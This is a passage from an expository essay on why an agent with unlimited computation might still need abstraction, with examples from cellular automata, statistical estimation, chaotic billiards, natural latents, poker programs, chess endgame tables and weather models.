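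K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs over some period. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given the agent's past inputs and outputs. If the agent's inputs and outputs are all zeros, its interactivity is close to zero, because a short program is enough with or without the past. Interactivity is also close to zero if the future consists of 1,000 new random bits, because the past doesn't help produce them. If the future repeats 1,000 random bits from the past, interactivity is close to 1,000.

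Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach has upper and lower bounds that depend on its capacity. They also study a practical version of interactivity that uses prediction errors instead of program lengths, and prove that an agent pursuing it is suboptimal if it stops learning. In their experiments, where the agent observed only its own actions, larger deep networks without nonlinear units sustained higher interactivity, especially when they had more layers. A deep network with ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, failed to sustain it.

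The proofs cover agents of every size, but only one kind of goal. The practical version of interactivity rewards an agent for behaviour that it can't yet predict but can learn to predict, so an agent that stops learning gets no further reward. By contrast, an agent that only has to reach the end of a hallway can learn the route once and then stop learning. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the link between interactivity and adaptability in general is speculative.

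Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues give three reasons for this. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution if there is one, and networks tend to favour simple functions that fit the data. If this is right, a large enough learned simulator might come close to the process that generates the world, and an agent trained in it could act in the real world without further practice. Jeen leaves open which hypothesis is correct, but expects the world to remain big in the short run.

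If large networks do converge, it may be because they have all found the same useful abstractions, not because they are approaching the ground level. Similarly, ten surveyors who map the same forest independently may all include the river and the bridge and leave out the same rocks.

### Systems with no shortcut

An agent may know a system's exact rules and starting state and still have no quicker way to predict what the system will do than to run every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, calls this computational irreducibility and argues that the world is full of such processes. By contrast, raising a number to a high power is reducible, because repeated squaring skips most of the multiplications.

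More computation still helps, because a faster machine can run more steps in the same time. But to predict its surroundings exactly, an embedded agent would have to simulate them faster than they change, using a machine that is only a small part of the same world.

Wolfram argues that brains cope because every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", simpler features of its behaviour that let an observer predict what it will do without computing every step. He associates concepts such as "rock" with these pockets. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, and he suggests that a bigger brain might use millions, since neural networks can already contain millions of clusters of activity that resemble concepts. However, he questions whether those clusters are useful outside their own place in the network.

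If Wolfram is right, more computing power gives an agent more concepts. Similarly, in Genewein and colleagues' example, an animal with more computing power learned to recognise medium-sized prey. Wolfram's predictions about bigger brains are conjectures, but researchers have tested the idea of predictable features in much simpler systems.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. In *Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata, Emergence, and the Predictability of Complex Systems* (2006), Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for rules that predict the blocks without using the individual cells. They found such rules for automata in each of Wolfram's classes of behaviour. Some of these automata can carry out any computation, so no general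 method can answer every question about their long-run behaviour.

Rule 146, which produces irregular patterns from most starting rows, shows how this can work. A cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Divide the row into blocks of three cells, and call a block full if all three are black. Three adjacent cells can all be black only if they and the cell on each side of them were black a step earlier. After three steps, a block is therefore full exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were full at the start. To find out whether a block will be full after 300 steps, an observer only has to check whether that block and the 100 blocks on each side are full at the start.

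The prediction is exact, but it usually gives little information. In a random starting row that is half black on average, the chance that a given block is full after three steps is 1 in 512. The coarse description correctly classifies nearly every block as not full, but it leaves out almost all of the pattern. It won't help an agent whose task depends on the colour of one particular cell, and that agent may have to run all 300 steps.

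## Reasons for abstraction that do not depend on computing power

An agent with unlimited computation could run all 300 steps of Rule 146 instantly, but it would still have to know the starting row. The colour of one cell after 300 steps can depend on 601 starting cells. If the agent has seen only 500 of them, more computation won't reveal the rest. Scarce data may therefore be a reason for abstraction that does not depend on computing power. Other possible reasons are that instruments have limited precision, most detail makes no difference elsewhere, and goals and messages are mostly about large-scale things.

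### Scarce data

*Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) studies an agent that estimates a Markov decision process from a fixed set of observations and then follows the best policy for its estimate. The agent finds that policy exactly, so computation is not a constraint, but the agent still has to decide how finely to divide the states.

A simpler problem shows why. Suppose a forest has 1,000 spots, and the hiker wants to estimate how good the footing is at each one. The hiker has 2,000 observations, two for each spot, and each gives the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the two observations for each spot gives a typical error of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

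The hiker could instead sort the spots into 10 groups of 100, such as "pine wood" and "marsh", and give every spot in a group the same value. Each group's average uses 200 observations, so the noise adds an error of 1/√200, or about 0.07. If the spots' true values typically differ from their group's average by 0.2, the combined error is √(0.2² + 0.07²), or about 0.21. The coarse description is more than three times as accurate as the fine one, even though it leaves out any differences between spots in the same group.

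Jiang and colleagues distinguish approximation error, the loss from treating different states alike, from estimation error, the loss from having too few observations. More data reduces only the estimation error. With a million observations, or 1,000 for each spot, the separate averages have an error of about 0.03, while the group averages still have an error of 0.20. The two methods are equally accurate at about 25,000 observations.

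For an agent that has to choose a whole policy, Jiang and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

2/(1−γ)² × (approximation error + estimation error)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The two errors are

approximation error = r + γRt / (2(1−γ))

estimation error = R/(1−γ) × √(ln(2NA/δ) / (2n))

Here r is the largest difference between a state's expected reward and its group's, t is the corresponding difference in the probabilities of moving to each group, and R is the largest possible reward for one step. N is the number of groups, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of observations the agent has of its least-tried pair of group and action.

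Having more groups increases the estimation error mainly by reducing n. If the agent splits 10 groups into 1,000 single states, each state has a hundredth of the observations, which alone makes the estimation error ten times larger. The increase in N raises the error by less than another third.

The bound is too loose to predict actual losses. Suppose γ is 0.9, R is 1, δ is 0.05, and there are four actions and ten perfect groups. The agent's total reward can't exceed 10, but the bound falls below 10 only after about 150,000 observations of each action in each group. The bound is still useful because it shows that the best level of detail becomes finer as data accumulates, as Abel found with Q-learning on a small grid.

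Jiang and colleagues also give a rule for choosing between a coarse grouping and a finer one when the agent doesn't know how good either is. The agent computes Q-values with the coarse grouping, updates them once using the fine grouping, and looks at the largest change. If the change is bigger than chance could easily explain, the agent switches to the fine grouping. The resulting guarantee is within a factor of about 1/(1−γ) of the one the agent would have if it knew the approximation errors in advance.

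### Whether an ideal reasoner would discard data

The agent in that analysis treats its estimates as exact. A Bayesian agent instead starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing the data, and revises them after each observation. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such an agent never expects to lose by looking at free information before it decides.

For example, suppose the hiker thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a ford is passable. Going to the ford is worth 1 if it is passable and nothing if it isn't, and going to the bridge is worth 0.7 either way. Without looking, the hiker should choose the bridge. If the hiker can check the ford without using time or effort, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. Whatever the hiker sees, going to the bridge remains possible, so checking can't reduce the expected value. It increases the value only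 if some observation would change the decision.

Good's theorem uses the agent's own probabilities, so an agent with a bad prior can still do worse after looking at new information. The theorem also assumes that the information takes no resources to collect, store or process. Unlimited computation removes the limit on processing, which is the usual reason for throwing data away.

In the forest, the group averages therefore did better than the separate averages only because both methods are crude. The hiker can do better by keeping all 2,000 observations and using the groups as a prior. The prior assumes that values in each group vary around a common average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best estimate for a spot then gives about 7 per cent of the weight to the spot's own two observations and 93 per cent to the group's average. With 1,000 observations per spot, the spot's own observations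 get about 98 per cent of the weight.

| Observations | Error of separate averages | Error of ten groups | Error with groups as a prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 25,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

This estimate is at least as accurate as the other two in every row. The gain is largest in the middle rows, where a spot's own observations and its group's average are about equally informative.

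The hiker doesn't need to be told the groups. There are about 10⁹⁹³ ways to sort 1,000 spots into ten groups, and an agent with unlimited computation could consider all of them, much as AIXI considers every program. In *Learning a Theory of Causality* (2011), Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum modelled a learner that simultaneously learns a general theory of cause and effect and the particular causes in several systems. The learner often acquired the general theory first, because every system provides evidence about it, an effect they called the blessing of abstraction. Similarly, after 2,000 observations, the hiker knows each group's average to within about 0.07, but the value of each spot only to within 0.20.

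Scarce data therefore gives an ideal reasoner a reason to have concepts such as "marsh", but not to use lossy summaries. Such concepts let it apply what it has learned in one place to another, and more computation doesn't make them less useful. More data does, but only for spots the hiker has already visited many times, since a new spot in the marsh has no observations of its own.

### Limited measurement

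The hiker can reduce the noise by revisiting a spot. But in a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so the agent needs to know the present state extremely precisely, and repeated measurements soon stop helping.

Suppose a billiard ball rolls at one metre per second and travels a metre between collisions, while a 70-kilogram person stands a metre away. The person's gravity moves the ball about 2 billionths of a metre off course before its first collision. Because the balls are round, with a radius of about 2.9 centimetres, this offset changes the angle at which the ball leaves by about 8 × 10⁻⁸ radians. Over the next metre the offset grows to 8 × 10⁻⁸ metres, about 35 times the offset at the first collision.

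Each further collision multiplies the error by about 35. By the sixth collision the error in the angle is more than one radian, so a calculation that leaves out the bystander can't predict where the ball will go. This rough estimate ignores friction, spin and the pull on the other balls, but including them would hardly change the number of collisions needed. Making the initial disturbance a million times smaller would delay the loss of predictability by only about four collisions.

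Popular accounts credit the calculation to the physicist Michael Berry but give different numbers. Anecdote's *The billiard ball example* (2007), which repeats the version in the book *The Black Swan*, cites Berry's 1978 paper *Regular and Irregular Motion*. In that version, the bystander matters by the ninth impact and every elementary particle in the universe matters by the fifty-sixth. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, cites another text by Berry and gives six or seven collisions for billiard balls near a bystander, and about fifty for gas molecules disturbed by one electron at the edge of the observable universe. Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* reports that Berry studied the electron and the molecules before billiards.

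This kind of argument predates Berry. Givental (2026) notes in *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics* that Berry referred to the physicist Boris Chirikov. In 1914 the mathematician Émile Borel argued that moving a gram of matter by a centimetre, far outside the solar system, would completely change the paths of gas molecules on Earth within a second.

Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, repeats Berry's calculation for air. The error in a molecule's direction after M collisions is roughly

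(l/R)^M × the error at the first collision

where l is the average distance between collisions and R is the molecule's radius. In air, l/R is about 1,000. Palmer considers a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy that moves its wing by a centimetre. The change in its gravity gives a molecule on Earth an initial error of about 10⁻⁹⁰, and 30 collisions multiply this by 10⁹⁰. A molecule has about a billion collisions per second, so its direction becomes completely uncertain in about 30 billionths of a second.

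A bigger computer doesn't solve this problem and can even add to it. Palmer points out that the molecule's path also depends on the electrons moving inside the computer that predicts it, so the program would have to represent its own computation. Emmy has this difficulty, but an agent outside the world, such as AIXI, does not.

Better measurement helps very little. If an error of size ε grows in proportion to e^(Λt), where Λ is a constant called the Lyapunov exponent, it reaches size L after a time of

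(1/Λ) × ln(L/ε)

Givental imagines an asteroid whose position astronomers know to within 1,000 kilometres. After ten years, the error has grown to the distance between the Earth and the Sun. If they instead knew the position to within 10⁻³⁵ metres, an improvement by a factor of 10⁴¹, they could predict its path for about 92 years. The growth rate is only illustrative, but at any given rate, each tenfold improvement in precision adds a fixed number of years.

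Givental notes that Berry's argument depends on outside influences, and the universe as a whole might have none. He therefore goes further and claims that differences in position smaller than about 10⁻³⁵ metres, the Planck length, have no physical meaning. He simulated a ball bouncing around a square table four metres wide with a round obstacle in the middle, then repeated the simulation with the obstacle's radius 10⁻³⁵ metres larger. The two paths visibly separated after about 30 bounces off the obstacle, which took nine seconds at 20 metres per second.

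Physicists don't agree on what happens to space at the Planck length, so Givental's claim is harder to assess than Berry's. But an agent inside the world would need abstraction even if the claim were false, because no instrument available to it comes near that precision and it can't measure every distant electron.

Givental notes that in some other systems, called integrable, errors grow only in proportion to time. A Planck-sized error in one of these would stay negligible for longer than the age of the universe. The hiker's route to camp is even more predictable, because the hiker can correct a misplaced step with the next one.

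In a chaotic system, an agent with unlimited computation could still make forecasts without abstraction. It would assign a probability to every exact state consistent with its measurements, work out what follows from each, and average the results. For a gas, this gives a precise forecast of the pressure but almost no information about which molecule will hit a given patch of glass at noon (an example from *The Structure of Opacity*). The agent can accurately forecast only high-level quantities such as pressure, and an agent that tracked only those quantities would forecast them about as well.

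### Detail that has no effect elsewhere

Even if an agent could measure every molecule, most of the measurements would be useless for predicting anything far away. To predict how a distant star moves the stars around it, an astronomer needs little more than its mass, position and momentum. Since about 2020, the independent researcher John Wentworth has used cases like this to develop the natural abstraction hypothesis. It has three parts: far-apart pieces of the world affect each other only through small summaries, those summaries are the concepts people use, and most other minds that learn about the same world will use them too.

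In 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner published a review, *Natural Abstractions*. They found that the theorems available at the time did not support several of the main claims, including the claim that different minds would converge on the same abstractions. They also criticised the lack of experiments.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, address part of the gap in the theory. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as the molecules in two separate parts of a gas. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables, which are quantities it doesn't observe directly. Alice may use the temperature, while Bob uses something different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob uses.

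Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent variable satisfies a condition called mediation, meaning that once the agent knows the variable's value, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Temperature satisfies this condition in a gas at equilibrium, because someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules in one part by examining those in the other. By the theorem, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work it out. Temperature satisfies this too, since it can be measured in either part. They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

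Mediation requires Bob's latent variable to contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Redundancy requires both X₁ and X₂ to determine Alice's variable, so her variable is something they have in common. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could choose X₁ as his latent variable, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He could likewise choose X₂. If Alice's variable is a function of his in both cases, then X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it satisfies redundancy.

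The result also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second batch has an average of about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Someone who knows the coin's bias has about 0.04 bits. The bias satisfies mediation, so knowing it leaves no more uncertainty, on average, than seeing the other batch.

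A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose two thermometers each show "hot" or "cold" equally often and agree 90 per cent of the time. Neither reading alone establishes any shared fact with certainty, so no exact natural latent exists. The reading on one thermometer satisfies mediation, but someone who sees only the other is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, out of a possible 1. If the readings are independent reports on the weather and each thermometer takes 100 of them, either set is enough to identify the weather almost perfectly, and the weather becomes very nearly a natural latent. Large objects are likely to supply natural latents too, because many of their parts carry the same information. For example, almost any small patch of a bicycle's frame in a photograph reveals the frame's colour.

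The theorem doesn't show that unlimited agents would think in natural latents. Bob's latent variable might be a complete list of the gas's molecules and their velocities. He could compute the temperature from that list, but he would never need to. Most arguments that a powerful mind would use the temperature anyway rely on it saving computation, which a mind with unlimited computation wouldn't need to do.

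However, if Bob has measured the molecules in just one part of the gas, those measurements help him predict the other part only by revealing the temperature. He would make the same forecast from the temperature alone. Temperature is therefore a lossless abstraction for this task, no matter how much Bob can compute.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem fills two of the gaps in the earlier work by stating exactly when one agent's concept translates into another's and by allowing for approximation. It still assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. An agent that divided the gas into odd-numbered and even-numbered molecules would find the same temperature, but other divisions of the world might give different natural latents, or none. The theorem also does not determine how many everyday concepts are natural latents. As evidence that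 many concepts are shared, Wentworth and Lorell cite babies' ability to learn words from a handful of examples and Huh and colleagues' work on the convergence of neural networks.

### Goals

The hiker wants to reach camp and doesn't care where each atom is on arrival. A reward of 1 in the tent and 0 everywhere else therefore sorts all possible arrangements of atoms into two groups. This grouping is a state abstraction, and it comes from what the hiker wants rather than from limited computing power.

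Even an agent with unlimited computation would need this abstraction, though only at the very end. It could simulate every possible course of action atom by atom, without planning in terms of rivers, bridges or camps, and then check whether the hiker is in the tent in each result. This is a good argument against the claim that high-level goals require high-level planning. But the check still has to treat an enormous number of different arrangements of atoms as the same.

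In a small enough world, the agent could replace the check with a table. Emmy's 30-bit world has about a billion states, so a table with one bit per state could record which ones count as success. Nothing in the table would represent a tent. But somebody has to fill in the table, and people who want the hiker to get home safely know what a tent is but don't know which arrangements of atoms count as one. They could label a few thousand examples, but the agent would then have to infer the rest from some assumption about which states are alike. The hiker had the same problem with unvisited spots in the marsh.

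A goal stated in high-level terms also has to keep its meaning when the agent's model of the world changes. An agent might first model the forest as solid objects and later as atoms. If its goal mentions tents, it has to work out what counts as a tent in the new model. Wentworth and Lorell ask the same question about scientific theories, such as when a concept from Newton's theory of gravity carries over to general relativity. Their theorem gives a partial answer. If "tent" is a natural latent in the old model, and the new model makes the same predictions about the relevant observations and explains what they have in common, then the new model determines where the tents are.

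The argument from goals depends on what the agent wants. For most human goals, only large differences matter. But a gem cutter who wants a flawless crystal cares about much finer detail than a hiker does, and an agent rewarded for turning one particular cell black in Rule 146 has a goal at the ground level.

### Communication

Agents also have to communicate. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Sending one bit about each molecule over a link that carries a billion bits per second would take about 800,000 years. A ten-word sentence from a vocabulary of 30,000 words carries at most about 150 bits, yet is enough to tell a companion that the bridge is out and the ford is safe.

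Like Emmy's memory, a short message has to group situations. If the hiker could be in any of 1,000 spots, each of the eight three-bit messages has to cover 125 spots on average. More computing power can only help the sender use the bits well, for example by removing repetition and giving the most common situations the shortest messages. If the hiker and the companion already know that the hiker is in one of eight places, three bits are enough to identify which one.

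A message works only if the receiver can interpret it, and a companion with an ordinary human brain understands "bridge" but not a list of atomic positions. The objection raised about goals applies here too, because a sender with unlimited computation wouldn't have to use the concept of a bridge in its own reasoning. It could predict from a detailed model how the companion would react to every possible message, and send the one with the best result. But to get the companion to take the ford, it would still have to find words that the companion already connects with fords, and simulating the companion's brain to find them would be a very indirect way of learning what "ford" means.

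Two agents with unlimited computation and an unlimited channel could exchange their complete records of the world, so they wouldn't have to choose what to send. With a finite channel, each could still leave out anything the other could compute, but they would have to choose which other facts to send, such as the results of new measurements. The best choice would depend on what each agent was trying to do.

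## Fields where computing power grew: games and weather prediction

The computing power used for poker, chess and weather forecasting has grown enormously, and programs in each field have dropped some abstractions and kept others. Algorithms also improved, so these cases don't cleanly isolate the effect of computing power, but they still show which kinds of abstraction disappear first.

### Grouping poker hands

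In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards, five public cards appear in stages, and every bet has a fixed size. According to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), a player can face 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, each a different combination of the cards the player can see and the bets so far.

Many of these decision points differ only in suits that have no bearing on the hand. Merging them is lossless and leaves 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points, about 23 times fewer. Lossless merging was enough to solve Rhode Island hold'em, an invented poker game whose tree has 3.1 × 10⁹ nodes. However, *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) notes that lossless merging doesn't shrink larger games enough. For years, programs therefore also grouped hands that were merely similar,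 solved the smaller game, and used its solution in the real one.

Early poker programs grouped hands by their average chance of winning against a random hand. *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) shows that this average ignores how a hand's outcomes are spread. A pair of fours has an average of 0.570, and a jack and ten of the same suit have 0.575, so the old method would group them. But the fours usually end up as a middling hand, while the jack and ten end up either strong or weak, so the two should be played differently. Comparing the whole range of outcomes puts the fours with a pair of sixes instead. The groups are still very coarse. The last betting round has about 2.4 billion combinations of private and public cards, and one abstraction in the experiments sorted them into 9,000 groups of about 270,000 each.

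Researchers measure the damage by exploitability, which is to games what value loss is to a single agent. Exploitability is how much less a strategy earns than the best result a player can guarantee, when the opponent knows the strategy and responds perfectly, averaged over both seats. The usual unit is a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. An agent that folds every hand has an exploitability of 750, because it loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. Professionals aim to win about 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a weaker opponent.

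For a long time nobody could calculate this number for limit hold'em, because checking every state of the game would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reorganised the calculation so that 72 processors could finish it in just over a day. The table gives results for programs from the University of Alberta, including Cepheus, which doesn't group similar hands at all. The last column shows how much each program lost per hand in actual play against Cepheus, with a margin of error of about 3.

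| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 1 | 0 |

Finer abstractions generally made strategies harder to exploit. In the 2011 measurements, a strategy from an abstract game with 115 million decision points had an exploitability of 267, compared with 235 for one from a game with 266 million. The exception, Hyperborean 2009, used a much finer abstraction but solved it in separate fragments. It became easier to exploit, even though it played better against Cepheus.

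### When a finer abstraction plays worse

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues had already shown in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009) that finer abstractions can make strategies worse even without such fragments. They used Leduc hold'em, which has only two kings, two queens and two jacks, so they could calculate everything exactly. When neither player's abstraction distinguished a jack from a queen as the private card, the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 272 thousandths of a small bet. When both players' abstractions distinguished all three ranks, exploitability rose to 360 thousandths.

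A smaller game, adapted from theirs, shows how this happens. The opponent has two replies, c and d, but the abstraction leaves out d. The agent's move B earns 5 against c and 6 against d. Move A earns 8 against c and nothing against d. An agent whose abstraction contains only B earns at least 5 in the real game. If a finer abstraction adds A but still leaves out d, the agent switches to A, because 8 is more than 5. A real opponent can then play d, and the agent earns nothing.

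For a single agent, extra options never make the best available policy worse. But when an agent in a game solves for a strategy that does well against a simplified opponent, extra options let it exploit weaknesses that the real opponent doesn't have. Waugh and colleagues prove that refining the agent's own abstraction never increases its exploitability if the opponent's side of the game is not abstracted.

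Solving even half the game without abstraction seemed to need too much memory. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, avoided this with CFR-BR, which computes the opponent's best replies for one part of the game at a time and then discards them. The 2012 program in the table used the same abstract game as Hyperborean 2011, but its exploitability was 37, compared with 106 for the earlier program. About two thirds of the earlier program's exploitability therefore came from how it chose its strategy rather than from the limits of its groups.

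How well a program plays also depends on how it divides up its memory. In 2013 Johanson and colleagues compared groupings that each produced about 57 million decision points. With CFR-BR, exploitability ranged from 65 to 106. The best grouping let the agent forget how it had classified its hand in earlier rounds. Forgetting alone didn't help, since a version that kept the original number of groups in each round scored 90, against 84 for the same method without forgetting. But forgetting let the researchers move groups to rounds where they were more useful. Removing one group from the last round made room for nine more in the third round, or 81 more in the second.

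### Limit hold'em without groups

In 1997, Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. Bowling and colleagues announced in *Science* in 2015 that they had essentially solved one form of it, limit hold'em. Their program, Cepheus, has a separate entry for every decision point that remains after the suits are merged.

The program repeatedly plays both sides of the game. At each decision point it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the strategy it was using. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. The new algorithm, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero, so the program uses an action that did badly before as soon as that action starts to do well.

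Storing these numbers in the ordinary way would have taken 262 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues rounded and compressed them to 10.9 terabytes, spread over the disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. One pass through the game took about an hour. After 1,579 passes, the exploitability had fallen to 0.986. This took 68.5 days, which is equivalent to 900 years of work for a single core.

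"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" calls the game "essentially" solved because a perfect counter-strategy would beat its solution by too little for anyone to notice. Someone who played that counter-strategy for 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, would complete about 61 million hands in 70 years. Even over that many hands, luck would hide an advantage of less than about one thousandth of a big blind per hand.

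By 2013 researchers had solved poker games with up to 88 billion decision points. Limit hold'em is about 160 times larger, even after the lossless merging. Much of the progress needed to solve it came from CFR+ and compression, not just from faster machines.

Cepheus doesn't use lossy groups of hands, but it still merges suits losslessly. People also reintroduce abstractions when they want to learn from the program. Nobody can study trillions of entries, so Bowling and colleagues summarise some of them as advice. For example, the dealer should almost never just call on the first action, which Cepheus does only 0.06 per cent of the time.

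### No-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips. The version that programs usually play has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so an improvement like the one that solved limit hold'em makes almost no difference. An abstraction that allows only four actions (fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything) reduces this to about 4.42 × 10¹³ decision points, according to *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020). That is close to the size of the limit game.

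*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) found that leading poker programs that grouped cards could lose more than three big blinds per hand to a worst-case opponent, about four times as much as they would lose by folding every hand. A program could avoid grouping cards, but then it had room for only a few bet sizes, which opponents could also exploit.

Poker programs improved by refining the abstraction during play. A program that has reached a late stage of a hand can ignore the rest of the game and use all its computation on what might follow. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) describe this approach in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* and show that it can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games. The opponent may have chosen to bring the hand to this stage, so the right strategy depends on what the opponent could have gained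 by playing differently earlier.

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, handles this problem by ensuring that opponents don't gain from steering play into the part it is refining. It starts with a coarse strategy for the whole game, then computes a finer one for the later rounds of each hand. When an opponent makes a bet that isn't in its abstraction, Libratus adds the bet and solves the rest of the hand again. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands.

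Pluribus, a six-player successor from 2019, considers between one and 14 bet sizes, depending on the situation. It groups hands only when it reasons about betting rounds after the current one. It thus uses coarse descriptions for the distant future, like the hiker who plans only the next few steps in detail.

Abstraction is still the usual approach to large poker games. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) describes the prevailing method as solving a compressed version of the game and translating the result back to the original. The paper also calls it "physically impossible" to run the standard algorithm directly on limit hold'em, which would need 523 terabytes of memory. However, Cepheus had solved that game ten years earlier with a variant of the algorithm and compressed storage.

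*Abstraction Agent* (2026) likewise calls exact solutions of large games intractable, and still sorts private cards into a limited number of groups. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) looks for a method that works beyond poker, and its tests use hand grouping, the established standard, as the baseline. Finer abstractions can still increase exploitability, according to the paper.

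### Chess endgames

Chess programs have replaced judgement with exact calculation only at the end of the game. An endgame table lists every position with a few pieces and gives the result under perfect play. A program builds the table backwards from checkmate. It first marks a position as won if the player to move can checkmate at once. It then marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a won position for the opponent, and as won if any move leads to a lost one. It repeats this until nothing changes, and any position left over is a draw. Value iteration works backwards from rewards in much the same way.

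The tables showed that some of the concepts people had used were wrong. Since the nineteenth century, chess books had taught that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by reaching a certain defensive set-up. In 1983 Ken Thompson's table showed that the bishops can generally win, though the win may take up to 66 moves. A program with the table doesn't need the concept of a defensive set-up, because it can look up each position.

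Complete tables now exist for chess endgames with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A supercomputer at Moscow State University produced the first set, about 140 terabytes in size, in 2012. The Syzygy tables, complete since 2018, cover about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions in about 18 terabytes, roughly a third of a bit per position. They save space by treating mirror images as the same position and by compressing regular patterns, so they still use lossless abstraction.

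Each added piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly 100, so a complete set for eight pieces would need about two thousand terabytes, which is possible but expensive. A full game starts with 32 pieces. With Shannon's estimate of 10⁴³ positions and the same compression, a table for all of chess would fill about 2 × 10²⁸ disks of the size that holds the seven-piece set, and the disks would weigh more than 2,000 times as much as the Earth.

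A program therefore still has to estimate who is winning in the middle of a game. In the strongest programs, a neural network has replaced most of the hand-written rules for making this estimate. If the search reaches a position with seven pieces, the program uses the exact result instead of an estimate.

### Storms smaller than a grid cell

Unlike a game, the atmosphere has no final position to calculate back from. A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the equations of physics to compute how air, heat and moisture move between them. The model estimates the average effect of anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud, with a formula called a parameterisation, which takes the cell's average values as input.

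A parameterisation is a state abstraction because it treats all arrangements of cloud with the same averages alike. If half of a cell holds 70 per cent of the moisture needed for cloud to form and the other half holds 110 per cent, cloud forms in the second half. But the average is 90 per cent, so a model that used only the average would predict a clear sky. The parameterisation has to estimate how unevenly the moisture is spread, and it will sometimes be wrong.

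One of the most important parameterisations is for deep convection, the rising air in thunderstorms that carries heat and moisture many kilometres upward. These currents are often only a few kilometres wide, so a climate model with cells 100 kilometres across can't represent them. With cells a few kilometres across or smaller, storms start to form from the model's own equations of motion. In 2007 the German weather service introduced a regional model with a 2.8-kilometre grid that dropped the formula for deep convection but kept one for shallow convection, which produces smaller clouds.

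Coarse models have long tended to produce summer rain over land around midday, several hours before most real storms. Models with kilometre-scale grids that drop the formula usually get the timing closer. They still don't represent storms fully, because a model needs several grid cells to capture the shape of an air current. Modellers disagree about whether to keep a weakened version of the formula when grid cells are between about 2 and 10 kilometres wide.

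Halving the width of a weather model's grid cells quadruples the number of columns of air and roughly doubles the number of time steps, so it takes about eight times the computation. Shrinking the cells from 100 kilometres wide to one therefore takes about a million times as much, even with the same number of vertical layers, and it removes the need for one major parameterisation.

Others remain because a one-kilometre grid still can't represent small turbulent eddies, shallow clouds, how droplets and ice crystals form and grow, or the absorption of sunlight by gases. A cloud droplet is about a hundredth of a millimetre across. Shrinking a one-kilometre grid to that width would multiply the computation by another 10²⁴, even without adding vertical layers.

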